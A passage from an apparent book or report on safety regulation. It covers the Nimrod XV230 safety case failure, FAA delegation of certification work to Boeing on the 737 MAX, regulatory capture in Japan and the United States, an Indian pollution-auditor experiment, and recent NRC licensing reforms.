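Leveson also complained that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or advice on how to write them, and hardly any tested whether safety cases made systems safer. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, later looked for such evidence in more than 50 sources and in interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. (An assurance case is the general term for a safety case or a similar argument about another property, such as security.) The paper identified seven benefits that people claim for the method and set out the evidence for and against each.

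Most of the support for safety cases came from experience and expert opinion rather than from comparisons of systems with and without them. Practitioners are well placed to say whether writing a case helped them think, but less so to say whether it prevented an accident. People who have built careers on a method may also judge it too favorably.

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA examined techniques that several researchers had proposed for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Supporters had usually offered one example in which a technique gave a plausible answer, instead of an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers, and advised against relying on them for approvals without more testing.

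Better evidence about how safety cases affect accidents will be hard to get, because accidents are rare and industries tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, together with many other reforms. Researchers could more easily test how well reviewers find errors. They could plant known errors in a set of safety cases, give half the reviewers a GSN diagram and half an ordinary report, and count the errors each group finds. For now it is reasonable to think that a good safety case helps and a bad one can do harm, but nobody has good figures for either effect.

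### The Nimrod and its hot duct

The best-documented bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, an RAF aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. In 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. It had been the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969.

Three changes to the design created the danger. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. The duct ran through the bottom of a bay beside a fuel tank, close to fuel pipes. British Aerospace added a cooling pack that used the same hot air in about 1979, and fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

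During refuelling, a tank could overflow through a relief valve ahead of the bay. Fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints, as had already happened in service. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227.

### How the safety case came to be signed

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, but work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun. According to Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work cost more than £400,000 and ran from April 2001 to March 2005, though his later speeches mention only 2004 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third,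 and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the report's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The percentages can't be added because some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a fire started by the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

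Either the project team or QinetiQ could have found this out by reading the reports. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ approved them without reading any. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and graded H73 as "tolerable".

The contents also included errors that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them.

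| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The duct carried hot air only while engines were starting | It carried hot air routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some insulation was in poor condition |
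| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | About 30 couplings leaked in 1988, and by 2006 there was roughly one leak a fortnight |

Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part in the work on the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, accepted at the later inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes. He said that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

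### The loss of XV230

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the aircraft's last flight. Eleven minutes after refuelling from an RAF tanker, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire broke through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the fire. Their last radio message came five minutes after the first warning. Soon afterwards the pilot of a Harrier flying above them saw the aircraft explode.

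Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel, with a leaking coupling second. If it was an overflow, the valve and the duct were both working as designed. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had failed. An analysis that covers only how each part might break would miss such a fire, much as Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX missed what working software would do with a bad sensor reading.

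### The review's diagnosis and remedies

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which made 90 recommendations, Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk, and that the MOD would then have dealt with it and avoided the loss. This is more plausible than most claims about what would have happened, because BAE Systems had already listed the duct fire as a hazard, even though it missed the route from the relief valve. The MOD also had a simple precaution available, which was to stop refuelling Nimrods in the air. It did so after the accident, according to a ministerial statement carried by Wired-Gov.

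Haddon-Cave blamed individuals in all three organisations, but also traced their carelessness to changes higher up. After a defence review in 1998, the MOD's support organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and reorganised repeatedly. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of his report, describes safety and airworthiness slipping "off the top of the agenda" in this period. An internal report had warned in 1998 about the conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying.

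Haddon-Cave's proposed "Risk Cases" would come with a single risk register, and front-line operators and maintainers would have a major part in writing them. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had advised safety case writers to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to say where work remained. They also advised against trying to reconstruct, decades later, the safety case that somebody should have written when the aircraft was new. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable tools".

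The MOD set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. Haddon-Cave had proposed that the regulator own each Risk Case, but under the authority's manual the owner is now the person responsible for buying or operating the aircraft. This seems better, since a regulator that owned the case would be judging its own work.

Ten years after the loss of XV230, changing the rules and the regulator had still not been enough to make people write good arguments. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim. Research it commissioned, completed in 2016, led to a new emphasis on the argument.

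### Disputes about the cause

An unsigned web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the decline ten years too late. It traces the decline to an RAF supply policy developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988, and says that audits and reports warned repeatedly through the 1990s that the policy was running down the airworthiness system. It accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding this evidence and not telling readers that he was contradicting it. It also partly defends Baber, who should have inherited a continuous safety case from his predecessors but had to commission one.

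The page relies largely on its own summary of those audits, so it is weak evidence that the review was wrong. The two accounts are also compatible, because a decline that began in 1988 could have worsened after 1998, and Haddon-Cave traced the design flaws to 1969. The date matters most for deciding which senior officers to blame, since he singled out two who ran the support organisation between 1999 and 2004. The date doesn't affect the findings about the safety case, because H73 was unclassified whichever policy had weakened the organisation.

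The coroner also disagreed with Haddon-Cave about the likely source of the fuel and about whether the MOD should ground the fleet until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave replied that the coroner had misunderstood ALARP. An aircraft with a known fault can meet the ALARP standard if the remaining risk is tolerable and removing it sooner would cost grossly more than it is worth. But the coroner had some reason for caution, because the MOD had already called this risk "tolerable" before.

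### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer doesn't need to be an expert in the system to ask these questions, although judging some of the answers will take one.

- What exactly does the top claim cover? It should name the version of the system, the use and the setting, and say what falls outside them.
- Have the people who operate and maintain the system read the case? Pick three statements about how they use the equipment and ask one of them whether they are true.
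- How many hazards are still open or unclassified? If somebody has closed or downgraded one recently, what new evidence did they have?
- What would have shown the most important claim to be false, and who went looking for it?
- Do the tests match the claims in version, duration, temperature and load?
- Which safeguards has somebody physically checked? A fire extinguisher in a document may not exist in the aircraft.
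- What happens if each major assumption is wrong, and who would notice?
- What did the authors change in the design as a result of writing the case? If the answer is nothing, they may have started too late or stopped looking too soon.
- Which improvements did the operator reject as too expensive, and what would they have cost when somebody first suggested them?
- Did the independent adviser read the underlying reports, and could the adviser have stopped the approval?

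## Delegating approval work to the manufacturer

The engineer who accepts a test report on behalf of the US government often works for the company seeking approval. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in many cases such people perform more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. Defenders of this system think the FAA could not function without it, while critics think it lets manufacturers approve their own work.

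### Why regulators delegate

The FAA has far more work than its own staff can do. In 2020 the Special Committee counted about 1,340 people in the FAA's certification service and about 7,500 designees. Designees are private individuals and organisations that the FAA authorises to act for it. Between 2013 and 2017 the service issued 4,173 certificates for modifications to existing designs and 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions, in addition to its work on new aircraft.

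Designees may also know more about the technology. An engineer who has worked on fuel pumps for 15 years will probably spot a bad pump test faster than an FAA engineer who covers the whole fuel system. The Special Committee adds that FAA engineers who came from industry can lose touch with new developments. But people who know a design well may share the assumptions behind it. Boeing's engineers assessed MCAS using the same assumptions about pilots that they used for all the company's models, and more engineers with the same background might not have questioned those assumptions.

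Delegation also saves public money, because the company pays the designees. In laws passed in 2012 and 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate more. But as early as 1973, Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the NTSB thought the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself, and people still argue along much the same lines.

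### From individual designees to company units

The federal government has used private individuals to examine aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor set up a programme of designated engineering representatives, individual engineers who do certification work on the government's behalf. Some are consultants and others work for manufacturers, as Boeing's representatives did on the 707 in the 1950s. The FAA assigns each engineer an adviser, who observes and rates their work.

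The aircraft industry grew quickly in the 1950s, and the government began delegating work to whole companies, starting with makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. By 2005 it had four separate schemes for organisations. The FAA (2005) replaced them with a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), to be phased in over several years. Boeing joined ODA in 2009 and used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X.

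Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and a unit of at least two people inside the company does the approval work. The FAA can withdraw the authority at any time and for any reason. When unit members act for the FAA, they are legally distinct from their employer, but they still depend on it for pay and promotion.

The new programme also gave companies more say over who does the work. The FAA does not consider itself to be appointing the members of an ODA unit. When it consulted on the proposed programme, Boeing, Piper Aircraft and an industry association objected even to the FAA reviewing each candidate, because the agency was supposed to supervise the organisation as a system. The FAA replied that it would review a company's choices until the company had shown it could choose well, and that experienced companies might eventually not need these reviews. By 2020, according to the Special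 Committee, the FAA oversaw the appointment process but was not directly involved in selecting members.

Of the 36 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, 11 broadly supported the proposal and 14 opposed it, including two unions that represent FAA staff. One commenter warned that supervising systems would reduce technical scrutiny and, in time, safety. The FAA answered that delegation would free its staff for more critical work, and that it had found delegated organisations' approvals to be as good as its own. That finding is hard to check, because a bad approval may do no harm for years.

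### One compliance finding from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer redesigns the smoke detector in a cargo hold, and the rules require the detector to alert the pilots within one minute of a fire starting. The table shows who would do the work if the FAA delegated the finding of whether the detector meets that requirement.

| Step | Who does it | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a smoke test, and propose that the ODA unit judge the result | Certification staff | Manufacturer |
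| Decide whether to delegate the finding | FAA engineers | FAA |
| Run the test and write a report to show compliance | Design engineers | Manufacturer |
| Read the report and find that the detector complies | ODA unit member | Manufacturer |
| Audit the unit | FAA oversight team | FAA |

The FAA decides whether to delegate a finding based on how dangerous a mistake would be, how new the technology is and how far it trusts the company. Under its internal guidance, the value of FAA involvement falls as trust in the designee grows. This is sensible, but early in a project the FAA depends heavily on the manufacturer's description of the design. If the plan describes a new kind of sensor as a "revised detector", the FAA may delegate a finding it would have wanted to keep.

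The unit member who judges the test needs at least eight years of increasingly responsible engineering experience. The company selects and pays this person. It must keep other duties from interfering with the work and have a programme to protect the unit from pressure over budgets and schedules. The unit's administrator must be a full-time employee of the company with at least five years' experience working with the FAA on similar projects.

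If the FAA had kept the finding, one of its own engineers would have judged the report. Once the finding is delegated, the FAA may never look at the report. Its oversight team audits the unit in detail every two years, and each team member reviews the work in their own specialty once a year. They could choose to review the smoke test, but there are many other findings to choose from. It is also easier for an audit to show that the unit followed its procedures than that it made a good judgement.

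A unit member might suspect that the test was too easy because the engineers used thick smoke in an empty hold. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members at Boeing had to try to settle such questions within the unit before involving the FAA's experts. Members could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. These steps may help keep advice consistent, but they also discourage people from raising doubts they can't yet prove.

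### The European alternative

A European airliner manufacturer normally needs a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which covers the company's system for designing aircraft and checking that they comply with the rules. The engineers who check compliance must be independent of those who did the design work, but they sign on behalf of the company, not EASA. EASA decides which parts of the evidence to examine itself, can accept the rest without checking it, and issues the type certificate.

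In both systems, company employees check most of the work and the regulator examines some of it. The European arrangement makes this more explicit, because no employee has to represent the government while working among colleagues who have a deadline. The American arrangement formally gives the regulator more power. A company can't appeal to the NTSB if the FAA withdraws an ODA, whereas its hold on an approval is more secure when the approval is a certificate. In 2003 Congress told the FAA to create a design organisation certificate too, with privileges similar to those of an ODA.

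Which items the regulator examines probably matters more than the legal status of the checkers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not tell how items were selected for presentation to the FAA's Boeing office. Other aviation authorities had published guidelines for this selection, which typically direct attention to critical or novel items and to those that past experience suggests need a closer look.

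### What the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

The certification work for the MAX was divided into 93 detailed plans. The FAA initially kept 58 and delegated 35, or 38%. It also kept 67 of the 129 flight test plans. It delegated more as the project went on, which the Special Committee considers normal because the FAA becomes more comfortable with a design over time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that delegating the acceptance of certification plans was not widespread, although it had not reviewed other companies exhaustively.

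The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. The Special Committee stresses that the FAA did this only after several years of design review. But Boeing decided to make MCAS more powerful in March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft. Much of that review can therefore only have covered the weaker version. If a regulator delegates an approval because it has become comfortable with a design, it needs to review the design again when it changes.

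The FAA's Boeing office had 45 people, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. When the Special Committee reported, Boeing's unit had 1,399 members, 1,004 of them in engineering. The 24 FAA engineers had to make the findings the agency kept for itself and also audit Boeing's unit, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. If they had taken over half of the unit's engineering work, each would have had to do the work of about 21 people. Unit members may have other duties, so the real gap was probably smaller, but the FAA could not have taken back much of the work without hiring many more engineers.

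### The evidence of undue pressure

An employer exerts undue pressure when it interferes with the judgement of staff who act for the regulator. A manager might threaten an engineer's job, or just ask her every morning why she hasn't signed a report.

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA. The House committee reports that 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. This result is hard to dismiss, because Boeing ran the survey itself and the employees answered before either crash could affect their memories. But the percentage doesn't show how often managers applied pressure, how severe it was, or that anybody approved an unsafe design. An engineer who once received an impatient email could give the same answer as one who faced repeated threats. Some of the other 61% may also have experienced pressure without reporting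 it, since people who fear their managers may not trust a survey from their employer.

The FAA had its own evidence of problems in Boeing's unit. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the agency's Boeing office interviewed unit members and made a formal finding about undue pressure, which led to corrective action. The FAA had also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016 and covered 13 enforcement cases, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people in charge of its ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company. But most of the 13 cases concerned known problems that Boeing had failed to fix or had been slow to report, so they are weaker evidence of how its unit judged new designs.

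The House committee's investigators received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. They found several cases in which Boeing's representatives told the company about important safety issues with the MAX but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Delegation can therefore fail even when nobody threatens the engineers, if a conscientious engineer reports a problem to her manager and assumes that she has done her duty.

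Unlike a survey, such records can show what particular people knew and whom they told. But they are poor evidence of how common the failures were, because the investigators were looking into an aircraft model that had already crashed twice. The investigators also examined only Boeing's ODA, so they could not show whether Boeing was worse than other manufacturers.

Two of the committee's examples show a failure of the FAA more than of delegation. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787, and the committee concluded that they did so to support Boeing's business interests. Taking work back from Boeing would not have prevented this, because the FAA already made the final decision.

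Many FAA employees shared the committee's worries. In a staff survey that a contractor completed in draft in February 2020, 54% of respondents in the certification service said the agency did not delegate work appropriately, and 56% believed that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. The respondents knew the system from the inside, but they answered after two crashes and had some interest in the answer, because designees do work that FAA staff would otherwise do.

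The House committee cited an October 2015 audit, done before the crashes, in which the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model and a risk-based process for overseeing ODAs. Auditors can judge whether an agency has enough staff and assigns them well, but they don't repeat the engineering, so they can't show that a particular compliance finding was wrong. The Special Committee defended delegation but still wanted the FAA to act quickly on recommendations from this audit and an earlier one from 2011, so the agency had evidently been slow to fix weaknesses that even supporters of the system accepted.

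### Whether delegation had gone too far

The House majority concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of the MAX's certification to Boeing, and that this had weakened the FAA's oversight and public safety. The FAA had intended the ODA programme to cover well-understood or low-risk designs so that its own staff could concentrate on new and critical ones. The MAX's new software, which could move the tail based on data from one sensor, was plainly a design for the FAA's own staff to review.

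The Special Committee found delegation "appropriate and effective" and rejected the label "self-certification", because the FAA decides what to delegate and supervises the work. It warned that dismantling the system could endanger a remarkable safety record. The fatality rate for American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while companies used delegation more. But training, technology and procedures also improved, so we can't tell from the record how much delegation contributed. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

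The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a position between these two, holding that the FAA can delegate a great deal without making aircraft less safe if it stays involved and supervises the work properly. But on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

This is compatible with much of what the House majority said. A regulator could safely delegate 90% of the findings if it kept the most dangerous 10% and understood them. But its engineers learn partly by making findings. If they make fewer each year, they may get worse at recognising which ones are dangerous, so heavy delegation may gradually weaken the oversight that is supposed to make it safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the Boeing office had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX.

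The FAA would also be making a mistake if it took back much of the work without the staff to do it. An overloaded FAA engineer could easily judge a smoke test less well than an experienced unit member would. With limited staff, the FAA would do better to keep fewer findings, chosen for their danger and novelty, and give its engineers enough time to study them.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

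The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft, which restores some of the control it had given up. Companies also may not now stop unit members from talking to FAA staff.

Congress also made it unlawful, with civil penalties, for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. This should deter open threats but will do less about subtle pressure, because it is hard to prove that a manager denied somebody a promotion for taking too long over a report. The company also still pays the unit members, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that who pays an inspector affects what the inspector reports.

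Under another reform, if the failure of an airliner feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the underlying human-factors assumptions before it delegates the related findings, except for routine tasks. This would probably have covered MCAS, since Boeing had graded its failure as hazardous in part of the flight envelope. But the FAA could still miss those assumptions if a company wrongly grades every failure of a feature as less than hazardous.

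The FAA had already set up a central office in 2019, under an earlier law, to make its supervision of ODAs more consistent. The head of aviation safety has overseen this office directly since April 2021, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*.

The 2020 Act also required a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety management processes and how they relate to its safety culture. The FAA appointed the panel in January 2023. The panel reported in February 2024 and made 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In a September update to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 and said it was tracking their completion.

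The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and manufacturers with delegated authority. They had a lot of practical knowledge, but several came from organisations with a stake in the system. The number of recommendations doesn't measure danger, and their split between Boeing and the FAA is little evidence of which was more to blame, because the panel's main task was to review Boeing. A panel on safety culture can identify conditions in which engineers might make bad findings or keep quiet about problems, but someone would have to examine a part to learn whether the engineers had approved an unsafe one.

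### Returning Boeing's authority over individual aircraft

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. Issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approvals for individual aircraft, is only one of the powers the FAA can delegate under an ODA. The FAA withdrew this power from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. It then returned the power in stages.

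| Starting date | Who issued certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, with Boeing limited to some aircraft |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing, for all aircraft of both types |

When Boeing's unit makes a design finding about the smoke detector, it decides that this kind of detector works. When it issues an airworthiness certificate, it decides, among other things, that a particular aircraft has the approved detector, properly installed. A mistake about one aircraft may leave its passengers without a working detector, while a mistake about the design puts the same bad detector into every aircraft built to that design.

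Returning the certificates is therefore not evidence that Boeing's engineers now judge designs better. The 2019 withdrawal was similarly limited, because MCAS was a design problem that checks on individual aircraft would not have caught.

The FAA (2025) cited a review of Boeing's production quality when it announced the first stage. Boeing and the FAA then certified the same models from the same production system in alternating weeks, which allowed a useful comparison. According to the FAA (2026), the findings on production quality over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

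This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's unit was not approving aircraft that the FAA would have stopped. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and may be less careful when the FAA pays less attention. Comparable results could also mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same defects. In 2023, when the FAA was issuing the certificates for every new MAX, one left the factory without the bolts that should have held a door plug in place.

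The FAA's better argument is that delegation frees inspectors from issuing certificates, and the agency plans to have them watch critical assembly work and look for risks earlier in production. This should improve safety if the FAA keeps enough inspectors in the factories, because a missing bolt is much easier to see before a mechanic fits a wall panel over it.

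## Keeping the regulator independent and competent

However much work a regulator delegates, its own staff must be able to recognise a bad design and refuse to approve it. To do that, they need knowledge, time and some protection from people who want the design approved.

### How a reviewer loses force

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor with a new emergency valve that is meant to open without electricity. Davies, an engineer at the regulator, suspects the valve will stick. The table gives five reasons why the regulator might approve it anyway.

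| Weakness | What happens to Davies's doubt | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agency also promotes nuclear power | Her managers think she is obstructing their own project | Give promotion to another agency |
| Only the company understands the valve | She can't tell whether its calculations are wrong | Hire specialists and pay for independent tests |
| The agency has too few staff | She has six other reviews and never reaches the test data | Provide money to recruit and keep engineers |
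| Politicians can overrule or dismiss the agency's leaders | Her chairman approves the valve to keep his job | Protect leaders' terms and publish their reasons |
| The agency can't refuse a deadline | A proper test takes 24 months, but the decision is due in 18 | Let the agency stop the clock or reject the application |

Fixing one weakness doesn't fix the others. If Davies moved to an agency that doesn't promote nuclear power, she still wouldn't know how the valve works, and an expert with a permanent job can still run out of time. One weakness can also make another worse, since an agency with too few engineers has to trust more of what the company tells it.

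Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A regulator is more likely to be captured if it also promotes the industry or depends on it for knowledge. But a regulator can fail without being captured, for example if its engineers are honest and independent but have too many designs to review.

### Japan before 2011

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the accident, the Japanese parliament set up an independent commission. After 900 hours of hearings, it found that the relationship between NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

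The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, it traced the root causes to the organisational and regulatory systems rather than to the competence of particular individuals. This fits NISA's position within a ministry that wanted to expand the nuclear industry. A NISA official who demanded an expensive sea wall would have made trouble for that industry.

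The tsunami estimates show the danger of a regulator depending on the operator for knowledge. TEPCO's alarming 2008 figure was internal, but a regulator with its own tsunami specialists could have calculated a similar figure from the government's 2002 warning. Moving NISA out of the economy ministry would not by itself have given it those specialists.

World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* interprets the commission as blaming Japanese culture and holding no single organisation responsible. This diagnosis is less useful because a government can reorganise a ministry much more easily than it can change a culture. The United States had also found it hard to have one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power.

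### The American split of 1974

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged and regulated civilian nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AEC handled a company's 1956 proposal to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his staff hadn't finished the safety review. The AEC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely, but the AEC still issued the construction permit.

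After the reactor reached full power, a problem with its sodium coolant melted two fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, so the incident is weak evidence that the permit was a mistake. The chairman's promise is much stronger evidence that he had prejudged the review.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion of nuclear power to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in important NRC offices. Many of the same people were presumably doing the same jobs, with habits that a new law couldn't quickly change.

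The NRC later faced the opposite complaint. In a 1994 study commissioned by nuclear utilities, 41% of surveyed plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for not complying with its requests. The utilities had an interest in that result, but the NRC's own inspector general agreed that inspectors didn't know how to focus on the more important safety issues. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third. The NRC then replaced its inspection system with one that both the industry and a prominent nuclear critic praised.

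Political pressure can therefore improve a regulator. In this case a senator demanded a better general method of inspection, which is much less dangerous than demanding approval of a particular reactor.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Regulators often rely on private checkers too, and these checkers usually have a reason to please the company. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. A two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people re-check their readings.

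Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. The new arrangement made the reports more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

The experiment is unusually good evidence for this subject, because most arguments about regulators rely on a single disaster with nothing to compare it to. But it changed several things at once, so the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the re-checks.

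The method also suits pollution better than aircraft or reactors. A second auditor can put another instrument in the same chimney and get an answer the same day. A second engineer might need months to check an estimate that a valve will fail once in a million demands, and could easily make the same mistaken assumption as the first. Random assignment is harder too, because a country may have only five people who understand the valve, and three of them may have worked for the company.

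Regulators could still copy the re-checks when the evidence comes from a repeatable test, such as a fire test or the nail test on the 787's battery, which gave a different result when investigators repeated it. The lesson about payment may apply even more strongly to complex designs, because an engineer who gives a paying client the benefit of the doubt on a hard question will probably never be caught, whereas an auditor who misreports a number might be.

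### New duties and deadlines at the NRC

Since 2024 the American government has been remaking the NRC, mainly to speed up licensing. The changes affect all five weaknesses in the table.

Congress began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which had overwhelming support from both parties. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the Act made it easier for the NRC to hire, lowered fees for advanced-reactor applicants, and required a new mission statement. Since January 2025 the NRC's stated mission has been to protect public health and safety "by enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. A reviewer could reasonably take this as an instruction not to waste time. The new wording moves the agency a little closer to promoting nuclear power, but a mission statement probably matters less than staffing and deadlines.

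President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC must also weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power, and it had until 23 November 2026 to revise all its regulations. To enforce the licensing deadlines, the order calls for caps on the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, so the agency might not recover the full cost of a slow review.

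The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year, and each takes five to seven years. By May 2026 it was working on 33 at once, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that the agency was rushing, saying that much of the technical groundwork was more than a decade old, but conceded that some rules would miss the deadline. The table shows the rules that matter most for this section.

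| Rule | Main change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Adds a licensing route for reactors of any type | Final on 30 March 2026 |
| Part 57 | Would simplify licensing for small, simple reactors | Proposed on 1 May 2026 |
| Licensing, oversight and siting | Would allow more flexible safety analyses and emergency planning zones | Proposed on 1 July 2026 |
| Demonstration reactors | Lets applicants reuse Energy and Defense department approvals as evidence | Final on 22 October 2026 |
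| Contested hearings | Sets time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months | Applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Advisory committee | Narrows the outside experts' role | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 |

Congress had asked for a rule like Part 53 in a law that took effect in 2019, before the executive order. Older reactor rules use a "single-failure criterion", under which a reactor must still perform its safety functions if any one component fails. Part 53 gives developers more freedom to use measures of risk suited to their design, as the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) explains. This could produce better designs, because the old criterion treats likely and unlikely failures alike. But engineers can apply the old criterion without estimating probabilities, whereas safety under Part 53 depends more on reviewers who can find mistakes in a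 probabilistic risk assessment.

Under the hearings rule, the NRC will now begin hearings as soon as practicable after it admits a dispute, without waiting for its staff to finish the technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Holding hearings during the review saves time without removing any analysis, but a reactor's opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's final conclusions.

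There is a fairly good case for some narrowing of the advisory committee's role. A nonprofit group that interviewed regulators and committee members found the committee's reviews valuable for new designs but generally not useful for familiar ones. Under the new rule, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues and have at least seven members, compared with nine recently. But according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), it will also lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days.

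Those powers allowed the committee to raise a problem nobody had asked it about. Approvals often fail because of hazards nobody has noticed, so this seems a poor place to save money. The NRC expects the whole change to save less than $400,000 a year. The rule could still change, because significant objections received by 17 December 2026 would stop it from taking effect automatically.

### Staff and workload

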